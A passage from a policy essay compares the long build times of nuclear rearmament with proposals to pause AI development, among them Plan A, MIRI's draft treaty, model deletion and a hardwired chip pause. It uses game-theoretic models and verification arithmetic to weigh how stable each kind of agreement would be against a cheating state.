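A long build time weakens the objection most when a crisis is short. The Cuban missile crisis lasted 13 days. A state that waited until such a crisis was over to decide whether to build would give up at most 13 days of head start, which is less than 4 percent of a decisive lead if that lead is 12 months. If both sides could assemble weapons from stored parts in two weeks, a state that waited 13 days might find its rival almost finished. Schelling's hair-trigger plans make sense in a two-week race, but hardly when a decisive lead is 12 months. In 1914, the armies were also racing over days.

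Rebuilding would also be less useful as a threat. Perkovich and Acton worry that a government with a virtual arsenal might start assembling it to show resolve, and provoke its adversary to do the same. A government that started building a factory during a crisis, however, would not have a weapon to threaten anyone with for years. It might still alarm its rival, but the two would have time to negotiate a halt.

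This depends on both sides needing years to rearm. Perkovich and Acton suggest that even a relatively passive posture might leave a former nuclear power only several months from a weapon. A hidden stock of plutonium could shorten that time further, and each side would know this was true of the other. Bollfrass thinks only the United States and Russia could conceivably hide enough material to stay close to a weapon. If so, the problem is limited to those two countries, but they have by far the largest arsenals.

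But a long war can outlast the build time. The Korean War lasted 37 months, the Second World War six years and the Iran-Iraq War almost eight. Iraq started its uranium enrichment programme in 1982, during the war with Iran, and still had no bomb when that war ended. The United States did build nuclear weapons in time to use them in the Second World War.

Few governments know at the start how long a war will last. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the wars still under way end each year. If work began on the first day of a war, a factory that takes 36 months to build would be ready before the end of one war in eight, while one that takes three months to restart would be ready before the end of 84 percent of wars. The longer build time makes starting then much less attractive, but a government that feared total defeat might still think a one-in-eight chance was worth the money. It could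 also improve its odds by starting earlier, when war first looked likely.

War also changes the possible responses to rearmament. Inspectors would probably leave, and sanctions would add little if the two countries had already stopped trading. Strikes would be easier to justify because the two sides would already be fighting. In February 1943 Norwegian commandos wrecked the equipment that made heavy water for Germany's nuclear research, and American bombers attacked the same plant that November. A side that controlled the air could keep destroying its enemy's new factories. If neither side controlled the air, both might finish rearming, and the first to finish would face the choice Schelling describes, with fewer reasons for restraint than in peacetime.

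Long build times for conventional arms have never done much to stop a long war from becoming a production race. Schelling pointed out that in September 1939 the United States had almost none of the munitions its forces later used. By the standards of 1944 it was close to totally disarmed, which slowed its part in the war but did not prevent it. A war between two nuclear powers that had kept their arsenals would be different, because either could destroy the other's cities in the first year. A new warhead factory that opened in the fourth year would matter little.

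## Unequal rivals and third parties

The two states in the invented example take equally long to build, want the same things and hide their work equally well. Real rivals differ in all these respects, and some face more than one rival.

### When one side builds faster

Suppose one state needs 24 months to build its plants and the other still needs 36. Each takes 14 months to detect the other's work and decide to build in response.

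| Who cheats | Cheater's first warhead | Rival's first warhead | Cheater's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The faster state | Month 24 | Month 50 | 26 months |
| The slower state | Month 36 | Month 38 | 2 months |

The faster state has much more to gain from cheating than before, and the slower state has more to fear. Even if both began on the same day, the slower state would finish a year after the faster one. Ford argued in remarks published by the Hudson Institute that a slower state would therefore start rebuilding earlier in a crisis.

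Ford (2011), in *Weapons Reconstitution and Strategic Stability*, considers it essentially impossible to equalize rebuilding speeds. Some old warhead designs and missiles would return to service sooner than others. Governments would also compete to rebuild faster, by choosing designs that workers can assemble quickly or by making parts in advance, and a country that couldn't keep up might improvise unsafe weapons. Skills also decay at different rates, so even if two states began level, one could be far quicker 20 years later.

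In Fearon's model of arming, a state attacks immediately if it can build arms sufficiently faster than its rival. Two states that start from nothing and build at constant rates keep the same ratio of arms however long they race, so the faster one gains nothing by waiting. If its odds of victory equal that ratio and conquest would add 80 percent to its income, it attacks at once when it builds more than 1.25 times as fast as its rival. With a smaller advantage, both states build at first and later reach a point where each has to guess what the other will do. Fearon describes this part of the analysis as preliminary.

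Production speed matters far less between states that keep their arsenals. If two rivals have 1,550 warheads each, and one makes ten a month while the other makes five, the faster one needs more than eight years to gain a 1.25-to-one advantage.

### When one side wants more

Fearon also considers a *greedy* state, which would gain from conquest, facing a *security seeker*, which would not. The security seeker builds only to deter an attack. If the security seeker were certain to build, the greedy state would save its money, because extra arms would win it nothing. But if the greedy state were certain not to build, the security seeker would save its money too, and the greedy state could then build and attack. There is therefore no equilibrium in which both sides' choices are certain, and each side builds with some probability.

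In one of Fearon's examples, a state's income is 1 per period, a unit of arms costs 0.5, and income in the next period counts for 0.85 times as much as income now. Conquest adds 80 percent to income. Averaged over time, a greedy state with no arms pays 0.075 for its first unit and gains 0.68 if the security seeker fails to match it. The greedy state therefore breaks even if the chance of no match is 0.075/0.68, or 11 percent. The security seeker builds with probability 89 percent, which leaves the greedy state indifferent between building and not building. The greedy state builds with a probability of only about 1 percent.

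Fearon interprets the model's random arming choices as uncertainty about leaders, who differ in ways their rivals can't observe. Each side faces a close decision without knowing which way the other will go. War can follow if the greedy state's leaders arm and the security seeker's leaders bet that they won't.

War is unlikely in all five of Fearon's examples, at least when the rivals start from nothing. Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the changes from the rows above.

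| Assumption changed | Chance of war from the start | Chance of war once each has one unit |
|---|---|---|
| None (the example above) | 0.2% | 2.5% |
| Future income counts for less (0.80) | 0.6% | 9% |
| Conquest adds 70 percent, not 80 | 1.5% | 46% |
| A unit of arms costs 0.4, not 0.5 | 0.5% | 11% |
| An advantage in arms counts for more in battle | 0.4% | 3% |

Counterintuitively, making conquest less valuable raises the risk of war here. When conquest adds only 70 percent, a greedy state with two units against one gains so little by attacking that even a small chance of being matched deters it. The security seeker therefore builds in only 6 percent of periods, and sometimes not building is a mistake.

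A security seeker may also not know whether its rival is greedy. Suppose each side has one unit and two each would be stable. With the original numbers, a security seeker should build if it thinks the chance that its rival is greedy is above about 13 percent. Better monitoring lowers this threshold because it shortens each period, so one round of building costs less. Two peaceful governments could therefore both arm as a cheap precaution. A new factory costs much more than one more weapon, so rivals without factories have less reason to arm in this way.

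### Open and closed societies

According to the forum post, closed societies have the advantage in secret and sudden racing, and open ones in discovery and wealth. Closed societies also have a cost advantage in this account, because they can hold down the prices the state pays, while open ones have to pay defence engineers more because private jobs pay well.

The evidence on secrecy supports the author, but not overwhelmingly. The Soviet Union hid the scale of its biological weapons programme for 16 years. In 1926, when Germany was a democracy, a newspaper and a former chancellor exposed its army's work with the Soviet Union, though the work continued. But other open societies have hidden more. The United States employed over 100,000 people on the atomic bomb during the Second World War without the public finding out, although Soviet spies did. American officials identified Israel's Dimona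 reactor in 1960, about two years after construction began, but American inspectors who visited in the 1960s never found its underground plant for extracting plutonium.

Routine peacetime information is more lopsided. Russia and China can learn roughly when the American pit plants will open by reading GAO's audits. The United States has published its warhead total, 3,748 in September 2023, while outsiders must estimate China's. El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030* (2026) reports that independent researchers put the total at about 620 at the start of 2026, and that the Swedish institute SIPRI estimates China added only about 20 in 2025. At that rate China would have about 700 in 2030, far short of the 1,000 or more the Pentagon expects. The United States also alleges that China has resumed nuclear testing, and officials from the two countries have met quietly to discuss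 it, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

In the invented example, suppose evidence of secret work takes two months to emerge from the open state and ten from the closed one, and each government then takes four months to decide. A closed state that cheats gets a 14-month head start, and an open one gets six. If a 12-month lead is decisive, only the closed state can profit from cheating. The open state then needs inspections more, while the closed state would expose more secrets by admitting inspectors. That makes the obstacle Coe and Vaynman describe harder to overcome.

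Openness today also reveals little about material made in the past. Ford told a workshop at the Hoover Institution that nuclear powers probably can't account for thousands of weapons' worth of old material. Most of it is probably just lost, but a state that joined a disarmament treaty in bad faith could hide some among the losses.

The record on discovery is mixed. The United States built the first atomic and hydrogen bombs, but the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental missile in 1957, and China's DeepSeek surprised American developers in 2025. The claim about resources has better support. In 1986 the Soviet Union had about 40,000 warheads and the United States had about 23,000, although the Soviet economy was perhaps half the size of the American one.

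Ford (2010), in *Is "Weaponless Deterrence" Possible?*, suspects that dictatorships would also find it easier to maintain a rebuilding programme, because in a democracy an expensive plant that produces nothing has to compete for funding every year. The long gap in American pit production fits this, though one pair of countries is weak evidence. If Ford is right, this weakens the post author's advice that open societies should hold large-scale production in reserve as a punishment, since they would be more likely to let the reserve decay.

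### Why similar rivals may have less time

Gan's model of an AI pause suggests that restraint can be easier between unequal rivals than between equals. In the model, a follower with less compute than the leader starts six months behind and gets 81 percent of its initial progress from *diffusion*, or picking up techniques the leader has already developed. If the leader halts, this follower has less to copy as it draws closer, so it needs 12.0 months to close the gap. A follower with as much compute as the leader can rely on its own research, which doesn't slow down in this way, and closes the same gap in 4.4 months.

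The monitoring needed to deter a secret advance is inversely proportional to the time available, so the stronger follower requires about 2.7 times as much. That is nearly 0.09 findings per month, but the two countries would pay for only 0.056. If monitoring cost half as much, they would pay for 0.111, and an agreement could begin.

With Gan's payoffs and the original monitoring cost, an agreement can begin only if catching up takes at least 6.9 months. If the follower copies nothing from the leader, the lead required depends on the follower's compute.

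| Follower's compute | Lead the leader needs |
|---|---|
| Equal to the leader's | 11.6 months |
| Half the leader's | 7.3 months |
| A quarter of the leader's | 4.9 months |

Two countries that are equal in both compute and capability have no gap to close. Whichever secretly resumes work is ahead immediately, so an agreement can hold only if being slightly ahead isn't worth much. Gan's condition for equal rivals is

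decisive lead ≥ ln[(T − R) / (C − R)] / (highest affordable monitoring intensity).

The right side is 0.383/0.0556, which is again 6.9 months. The two countries can't afford enough monitoring to deter cheating if a six-month lead is decisive, but they can at least begin if a decisive lead takes nine months of full-speed progress.

Equality does make the follower easier to deter. In Gan's main example, each country can expect half the control over AI after a contested race. If the leader could expect 60 percent, the follower would gain less from the agreement, and deterring the follower would take a 43 percent chance of timely detection instead of 32 percent.

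These results depend on the assumption that the leader suffers a serious loss as soon as the follower overtakes it. In Gan's simulation, a leader that waited out a 36-month pause while the follower cheated would still finish first, because its research is so much faster. If only finishing first mattered, the weaker follower would have little reason to cheat, and an equal rival would look even more dangerous by comparison.

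Fearon studies whether states that arm will attack each other, while Gan studies whether an agreement not to build can last. In Fearon's model, equal states usually build up to a peaceful balance, while unequal ones run some risk of war. This appears to contradict Gan, but equality may well both help rivals deter each other once they are armed and make it harder for them to stay unarmed. For rivals without plants, Gan's warning applies mainly when they can respond only by building up themselves. A state that can strike a construction site still has most of the build time to do it, however similar its rival is.

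### When one restart sets off others

A state that starts rebuilding to counter one rival may alarm other countries too. Ford called this danger "wildfire proliferation" in a 2010 essay. If many countries could build nuclear weapons, each would have to hedge against the capability and speed of every possible enemy. The dozen disarmed countries that Schelling imagined would form 66 pairs of possible rivals.

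False alarms would also become more common with more countries. If monitoring produces a false alarm about each honest country in 5 percent of years, the chance of at least one false alarm in a given year is about 10 percent with two countries and 46 percent with a dozen. If any country's restart sets off the others, one mistaken response may restart them all.

Alliances could spread the reaction further. At the Hoover workshop, Ford gave the example of a disarmed nuclear power that resumes production to protect an ally in a regional crisis. Countries with no part in the crisis might begin crash programmes. The ally might also want its own weapons, knowing that its protector would have to build some first. The Center for Global Security Research (2025), at an American weapons laboratory, warns that doubts about American protection may soon lead one or more allies to acquire nuclear weapons,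 and that others could follow. The Quincy Institute thinks a three-way arms race would give scores of countries an incentive to arm.

Past predictions of this kind have mostly been too pessimistic. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. North Korea first tested a bomb in 2006, but neither South Korea nor Japan has built one. However, American protection probably explains part of their restraint, and a disarmed America could offer much less protection.

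Additional countries can also help enforce restraint. If two honest states each have an independent 32 percent chance of catching a third in time, at least one will do so 54 percent of the time. This helps only if the state that finds the evidence can persuade the other or is willing to act alone.

### Two rivals against one

The United States faces two nuclear rivals that might act together, or one might exploit a US war with the other. Ford (2025), in *“Type A” versus “Type B” Proliferation Risk*, calls this the "three-body problem".

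It makes a balance of forces much harder to achieve. Suppose three states have *a* weapons each, any of them can add *g* by surprise, and an attacker needs *m* times the defender's arms. If two of them combine against the third, the condition for stability changes from a > g/(m − 1) to

2(a + g) < ma, which is the same as a > 2g/(m − 2).

With a surprise addition of 70 warheads each, the lowest stable levels are:

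| Advantage needed to win | Against one rival | Against two together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 36 each | 141 each |
| 2 to 1 | 71 each | No level |
| 1.5 to 1 | 141 each | No level |

If a two-to-one advantage is enough to win, three equal arsenals are never safe, because any two of them together are twice as large as the third. One state could protect itself by having a larger arsenal than either of the others, but all three can't do this at once. Governments can also make demands that are incompatible. If the United States insists on matching Russia and China combined, and Russia insists on matching the United States, both can get what they want only if China has no weapons.

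New START's limit of 1,550 deployed warheads was designed for two countries. If the United States and Russia returned to that limit and China deployed 1,000, the United States would face 2,550, or about 1.6 times its own number. Balzer (2026), in *A Note on Uploading Nuclear Warheads*, argues that the Trump administration would be right to load more warheads, while Inkstick's *No, the US Doesn't Need More Nuclear Weapons* (2026) argues the opposite. How many warheads a country needs depends largely on what they are for. A country that only needs to be able to retaliate can deter two rivals with the same hidden submarines, as long as enough warheads would survive an attack by both. A country that plans to destroy enemy missiles in their silos needs more warheads for every silo China adds.

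Factories raise the same difficulty. To match Russia and China in a production race, the United States would need roughly their combined output, and each of them would then face a rival that could build about twice as fast. If only the United States and Russia agreed to close their plants, China would be the only one of the three still building. That might be tolerable for a while, since even at 100 warheads a year China would need about 31 years to reach the current American stockpile of 3,700. But the United States and Russia would want to reopen their plants long before then, and they would need to agree in advance on how much Chinese growth justified it.

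The three presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no limits. According to the Arms Control Association, President Trump said that China had asked whether the United States would cut 2,000 weapons if China halted its build-up. Xi Jinping's statement before the meeting left out China's usual condition that the other two make deep cuts first.

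The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* (2026) suggests that the United States, Russia and China might eventually all accept New START's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, since China is unlikely to exceed it even if it fills all its launchers. It warns that a promise to keep to this limit could become unstable without formal verification. Equal limits would also let any two of the countries deploy a combined 1,400 missiles and bombers against the third's 700. Russia has asked that Britain and France join any multilateral talks, which would add two American allies to the count.

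The United States, China and Russia may not want the same result. An article for the Pacific Forum argues that they have incompatible ideas of strategic stability, and that at least two of them may see an advantage in some instability. A government that sees such an advantage might not want a long build time on all sides, even if inspectors could guarantee it.

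## Proposals to remove racing capability in AI

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that rivals could not hold back from superintelligence even if both feared it. He reasons that any government worried enough to want a treaty would also see that falling months behind might mean staying behind for good. He says arms control would be "extremely unstable" in a close race because either side could too easily break out of the agreement. He proposes instead that an alliance of democracies keep a healthy lead and use part of it to work on safety.

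Aschenbrenner's objection is, in effect, that a decisive lead in AI may be only a few months long, in which case a counter-build-up would usually come too late. But the objection describes two countries that already have the chips, models and researchers. If neither had them, a cheater would get the same head start but would have to build the capability first, and its rival could use that time to stop it. Removing racing capability therefore answers the objection only if some government is able and willing to stop the cheater.

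Fear of the technology might also hold a government back. Hunter Ash, who is sceptical of AI safety, sees no parallel with nuclear deterrence, because a state that refrains from building superintelligence has nothing to retaliate with if its rival succeeds. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* replies with a simple model. Winning the race is worth W, losing it costs W, and losing control of the AI costs each side D. If *p* is the chance that the winner loses control, a state that builds alone can expect (1 − p)W − pD, while mutual restraint is worth 0. Building alone is therefore a mistake if

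p > W / (W + D).

If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10 percent risk of losing control is enough to deter a government from racing. If the two are equally large, the risk has to exceed 50 percent, which is roughly the figure Ash has in mind. Neither result depends on retaliation. But mutual racing remains an equilibrium, so each government also has to believe that the other fears losing control.

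### What each proposal would take away

Four recent proposals would restrain AI, each by targeting a different part of the capability to race. Plan A, which the forecasters at the AI Futures Project recommend in *AI 2040* (2026), would keep the chips and put them under inspection. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt work on superintelligence, published a draft treaty that would limit training and research (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025). A proposal posted online in September 2026 would delete the strongest models. The "hardwired pause" of October 2026 would replace the chips.

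The last column gives rough estimates for a state that openly abandons the agreement, except in the third row, where it gives the proposal's own target.

| Proposal | What it removes | What it leaves | Time before a state could race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Secrecy, and progress above a shared ceiling | Chips, factories and models | Days or weeks |
| MIRI's draft | Large training runs, private clusters, some research | Monitored chips and existing models | Days or weeks |
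| September proposal | The strongest models, and some chips | Weaker models and the remaining chips | Two to three years to reach dangerous AI |
| Hardwired pause | Chips that can train new models | Factories, chip designs and existing models | Months with a leading factory, years without |

### Pausing with the chips in place

Under Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race. They let AI improve under a ceiling that they raise together, pause in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Nearly all chips go into licensed data centres that the other side's auditors can enter. *Introducing Plan A* expects the monitoring equipment to take a year or two to develop. It also suggests that China might agree because it is behind and an enforced tie would improve its position.

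Plan A would leave both countries with more racing capability. According to *Additional research for Plan A*, the plan restricts algorithms because, unlike chips, they can leak to a hidden project, but it deliberately lets declared computing power grow. The paper's median estimate for a secret project was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance of detection. If the declared total grew from 100 million to a billion, a project of that size would shrink from 1.5 percent of the total to 0.15 percent. Kahn made the same point about secret stockpiles of warheads. The drawback is that both countries would have far more chips to race with if the agreement collapsed.

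In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman disputes the claim that Plan A would work without trust. Each side would still have to trust the other's first declaration of its chips, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and whoever settled disputes. Friedman adds that, by the project's own assessment, many of the necessary systems don't exist and some of the core work has not started or is behind schedule. AI Frontiers describes a form of inspection that needs less new technology. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the AI companies, with read-only access to messages, work logs and code, and would use the companies' existing monitoring systems.

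Friedman's other objection is harder to answer with better inspection. Monitoring can show whether a state is complying, but it can't give the state a reason to keep complying after its leaders or its relative power change. This is a problem for any treaty, but it is worse when the chips are still in place, because a new government that no longer wanted to comply could act within days.

MIRI's draft also leaves most chips running, but only for existing models and small training runs. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban is strict enough to rule out training a model like DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Owners would have to move any cluster stronger than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into a monitored facility.

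If an H100 manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, as assumed earlier, a cluster of exactly 16 would need almost five years to reach the banned size:

10²⁴ / (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds.

Sixty such clusters working together could do it in a month. This helps explain why the draft would also restrict research on training across scattered sites.

By the same arithmetic, the limit offers much less protection against a state that cheats openly. A monitored data centre with 100,000 H100s could pass the limit about seven hours into training and reach 10²⁶ operations in a month. Both sides would therefore still be able to race at short notice.

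The draft's withdrawal rules are meant to address this. According to MIRI's *Summary*, a withdrawing state must give 12 months' notice, during which the other members may make sure it doesn't keep the capacity to develop superintelligence. A state planning to race would have little reason to give notice, so the draft also permits sanctions and, in extreme cases, cyberattacks or military strikes on the facilities involved. An executive council, consisting at first of the United States and China, would have to approve short-notice inspections unanimously. That appears to let either country block an inspection of itself, although both would keep using their own intelligence services.

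Limits on research are harder to verify than limits on chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* considers software that would scan the work of monitored chips for forbidden research. But running a model takes relatively few chips, so according to the paper, scanning would give high confidence only if it covered virtually every relevant cluster. Otherwise, a state could develop better methods on a small secret cluster and use them elsewhere.

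Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their proposal the world would forgo useful AI and the United States would give up its lead. They also acknowledge that industry and financial markets would suffer, inspections might expose secrets, and the system could create some openings for authoritarian control. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10 percent chance of human extinction intolerable. A government that put the risk much lower would think the drawbacks outweighed the benefits.

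### States that don't join

Scher and colleagues estimate that a halt by the United States alone might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If both countries stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, the next competitor might catch up in a couple of years.

MIRI proposes denying outsiders the means to race. Members would stop selling them chips and chipmaking machines, and the chips they already had would gradually wear out. States that joined could use the members' monitored computers, while those that stayed out would face trade restrictions. Members would also forbid their citizens to help with banned research abroad. This differs from the arrangement in the forum claim because members would keep their chips while outsiders lost theirs.

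MIRI concedes that small countries might find monitoring expensive and that a few researchers who moved abroad could help an outside project a great deal. It also concedes that better algorithms could reduce the advantage in chips, though it thinks a state with few chips would need many years to do this.

Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* doubts that treaties can remove the capability to race. Four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognized five nuclear powers, and the article credits American protection more than the treaty for the restraint of other countries. This is a fair warning about relying on signatures, but MIRI's coalition would rely more on its control of the chip supply, which is much more concentrated than the supply of centrifuge parts. However, the coalition would have little to offer a country outside it that felt unsafe,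 and the article considers insecurity the most important motive for acquiring weapons.

### Setting the limit by build time

The September 2026 proposal chooses a build time first and then sets limits to achieve it, as the negotiators of the 2015 Iran deal did. It aims for a build time of two to three years to get from the strongest permitted AI to AI that could improve itself without human help or enable biological attacks. The target is long to allow for error. Governments would still have time to react if an estimated three years turned out to be one, but they might not if an estimated one year turned out to be four months.

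The proposal's author expects fully self-improving AI within one to two years at the current pace, so permitted models would have to be weaker than the best ones in use. The proposal suggests deleting at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1, though its author calls this a gut instinct. Limits on chips could partly replace limits on models. In the proposal's example, permitting GPT-6 with a certain number of chips might give the same build time as permitting the weaker Fable 5.0 with twice as many. If someone leaked a more efficient training method, the authority in charge could delete another generation of models to restore the margin.

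Deletion alone probably wouldn't add enough time. The best openly published models are six to eight months behind the private ones, so deleting the private ones would stretch one to two years to between 18 and 32 months. The rest would have to come from cutting the number of chips, and the effect of that is uncertain. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the last, so a company that gave up many of its chips would lose less ground than one might expect. Halving the number of chips might therefore fall well short of doubling the time, as a simple calculation suggests it would.

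Deletion is also very hard to verify, because a model can fit on a few storage drives and nobody can prove that no copy exists. Like the plutonium in Schelling's refrigerator, a hidden copy would be useful mainly to a state that expected others to have kept their promises. It could also make more work for inspectors. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might lose the ability to restrain AI, would let people run existing models because they aren't catastrophically dangerous. If a catastrophically dangerous model ever existed, inspectors would have to monitor even the small clusters capable of running it.

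### Replacing the chips

More than two dozen researchers proposed the hardwired pause in a working paper in early October 2026. Three of them, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, describe it in an op-ed, *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, which Mint published in English. Factories would switch from chips that can train frontier models to *inference-only* chips, which run finished models but are impractical for training new ones. Some of these chips would have an approved model built permanently into their circuits. As the new chips became available, owners would retire the old ones. The researchers think the pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

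Once the training-capable chips were gone, a government that wanted to race would first have to get new ones. The hardwired pause therefore comes closer than the other three proposals to making both sides unable to race. But the factories would need years to make enough replacement chips, and until then both countries would keep their training-capable chips and rely on inspectors, as they would under Plan A.

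The factories would remain even then, and a plant that makes inference-only chips could presumably switch to training chips, whose designs already exist. A leading chip takes three to four months to produce, so a government that controlled such a plant might have 100,000 training chips within a year, compared with three to five years if it had to build the plant first. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could halt chip production altogether because so few companies are involved. That would lengthen the build time but also cut off the supply of inference-only chips. Aarne and Petrie mention the possibility of dividing the supply chain so that no country or bloc can make chips alone.

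William Fithian, a Berkeley statistician who co-wrote the proposal, said in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that cheating would be difficult because frontier training runs are so large. GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips, and all of China has less hardware than OpenAI. This is more reassuring about declared data centres than about undeclared chips. If the search for existing chips missed 1.5 percent of them, or about 300,000, and a single state held them all, that state could repeat a run of that size in about two months, assuming its chips were as fast as OpenAI's.

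A cheating state's rivals would have many millions of chips under Plan A, but under a completed hardwired pause they would have none that could train a competing model. The cheater would still have to turn better AI into military or economic power, and building factories for robots and weapons would be much harder to hide. Even so, a thorough search for existing chips matters more to the hardwired pause than to any plan that leaves the chips in place.

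The op-ed itself mentions the need for a good census and warns that American and Chinese leaders may lack the patience for a long agreement. Without regulation, the companies that owned the approved models could become privileged monopolists. To limit the loss to science, the op-ed suggests internationally governed preserves where researchers could still use training-capable chips openly. The host country might seize a preserve, a danger the American committee of 1946 also saw in internationally owned nuclear plants.

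### Which agreement leaves a cheater the smallest advantage

Aarne and Petrie address the objection that AI agreements would be unstable, citing Aschenbrenner. They compare two kinds of agreement to see which would do least to improve the first cheater's chance of winning the race. In a *verification-based* agreement, devices attached to the chips report how countries use the chips but don't prevent any use. In a *ruleset-based* agreement, the devices block forbidden computations, and governments can change the rules only by jointly signing an update.

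Aarne and Petrie think verification would probably be more stable than a ruleset, as long as it dealt with the dangers that led to the agreement. A ruleset stops governments from simply walking out, but a government that secretly found a way round the restrictions could race while its rivals were still trying to unlock their own chips. Under verification, the devices only report, so rivals can abandon the agreement as soon as they detect cheating, which keeps the race more even. Aarne and Petrie make an exception for a technology that could bring a decisive advantage before anyone could respond, perhaps within hours, though they don't find this particularly plausible at present.

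Verification leaves a *compute overhang*, a large stock of unrestricted chips that both sides could turn to dangerous projects at once if the agreement failed. In the model, this danger also discourages cheating. If the overhang raised the chance of catastrophe from 10 to 20 percent, the first cheater would need an 83 percent chance of winning, instead of 74 percent, for cheating to be worthwhile. A government that cheated anyway would start a more dangerous race.

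This reasoning can be extended to physically removing chips. Suppose a government needs six months to detect a rival's secret training and decide what to do. It can restart its own training in one month if it still has its chips, but needs 12 months to make new ones if it has scrapped them.

| Rival's chips | Cheater's chips | Cheater's lead | Time left to stop the cheater before it can train |
|---|---|---|---|
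| In monitored data centres | Already available | 7 months | None |
| Scrapped | Hidden | 18 months | None |
| Scrapped | Still to be made | 6 months | 6 months |

Keeping the chips limits the damage from a hidden stock. If the cheater has no hidden stock, removing the chips barely changes its lead but gives the rival six months to cut off supplies or attack the project. If a five-month lead would be decisive, as Aschenbrenner fears it might be, a rival that could respond only by racing would lose in all three cases. A rival that could also stop the cheater would have time to do so only if the chips had been removed and there was no hidden stock.

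Hardware could reduce the problem of hidden chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest chips that need a signed operating licence, so that governments could refuse licences to any that went missing. Inspectors would also test a random sample of finished devices for tampering. Testing one in 1,000 would catch a batch of 1,000 tampered devices about 63 percent of the time, and a batch of 10,000 almost certainly. But stealing a powerful model might take only one tampered device, which this test would almost certainly miss. Licences also would not affect the millions of chips made without them.

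### Where the United States and China stood in late 2026

Neither government had accepted any of these plans. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to control the pace of automated AI research through international coordination, according to the think tank IFP. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed. President Trump rejected a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. In November Nautilus wrote that both governments had so far refused to slow AI through regulation.

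The two countries do have a bilateral dialogue on AI. In August IFP recommended using it to write joint guidelines for managing rapid gains in capability and to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. MIRI's suggested path to its treaty begins with a joint promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Secure channels between officials and advance notice of major training runs would follow, and binding limits would come later.

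Trump's reluctance fits Aarne and Petrie's model, which predicts that a leading country will hesitate to join an agreement if it thinks it will probably win and that catastrophe is unlikely. If the United States gave itself an 80 percent chance of winning and valued victory 1.5 times as much as an equal agreement, it should join only if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17 percent. China could lower that threshold by offering concessions.

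ChinaTalk argues that the United States could slow down without waiting for a deal, because Chinese companies would then have less to copy. It estimates that China is six to seven months behind and that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese companies couldn't learn from American models and methods. This argument is for a partial slowdown. If the United States stopped completely, China would eventually catch up.

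Wesley Holliday, who co-wrote the hardwired pause proposal, thinks a lack of political will may be its greatest obstacle, but that this could change within months if AI-enabled attacks began to cripple infrastructure. An agreement made that quickly would almost certainly leave existing chips in place at first, because factories would need years to replace them.

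## How build time changes while both sides hold back

The 2015 Iran deal would have become weaker with age even if Iran had kept every promise. A cap on old centrifuges kept Iran about a year away from a bomb's worth of uranium, but the cap was temporary. In April 2015 President Obama told an interviewer that by the deal's 13th to 15th years, better centrifuges could shrink that time almost to zero. With five times the output per machine, the permitted 5,060 centrifuges would need only

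4,400 / (5,060 × 4.5) = 0.19 years,

or about ten weeks.

A change like this can make the timing conditions fail even if neither side cheats. In the invented example, a strike lands in month 15 and the plants take 36 months to build. If build time fell by a fifth every year, it would be 23 months after two years and less than 15 after four, so the strike would land after the plants were finished. A rival that could respond only with a counter-build-up would still be 14 months behind, but that delay would be more dangerous because production would be faster.

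### Forces in both directions

| Force | Effect on build time | Nuclear example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better methods | Shortens | Centrifuges replace older enrichment plants | Training needs less compute |
| More equipment | Shortens | Civilian enrichment grows | New data centres |
| Spreading knowledge | Shortens | A Pakistani network sells centrifuge designs | Companies copy the leader's techniques |
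| Faster research | Shortens | Computer simulation of designs | AI writes code and runs experiments |
| Lost skills | Lengthens | Experts retire | Research teams break up |
| Closed plants and scrapped equipment | Lengthens | Rocky Flats closes | Chips wear out without replacement |

Better methods can also lengthen the detection delay. The early nuclear powers enriched most of their uranium by gaseous diffusion. Centrifuges use roughly a fiftieth of the electricity, so a small centrifuge plant is much easier to hide.

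Skills can disappear without anyone noticing. The American W76 warhead, carried on submarine missiles, contains a classified material code-named Fogbank, which workers at Oak Ridge stopped making around 1989. When NNSA decided in 2000 to refurbish the warhead, it needed more Fogbank. GAO reported in 2009 that the agency had kept few records of how to make it and that almost everyone who knew how had retired or left.

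Engineers built a new plant and reconstructed the old process, but the product was faulty. They eventually found that modern purification was removing an impurity the material needed. The original workers hadn't known the impurity mattered, so complete records might not have helped. The problem delayed the first refurbished warhead by about a year and cost $69 million.

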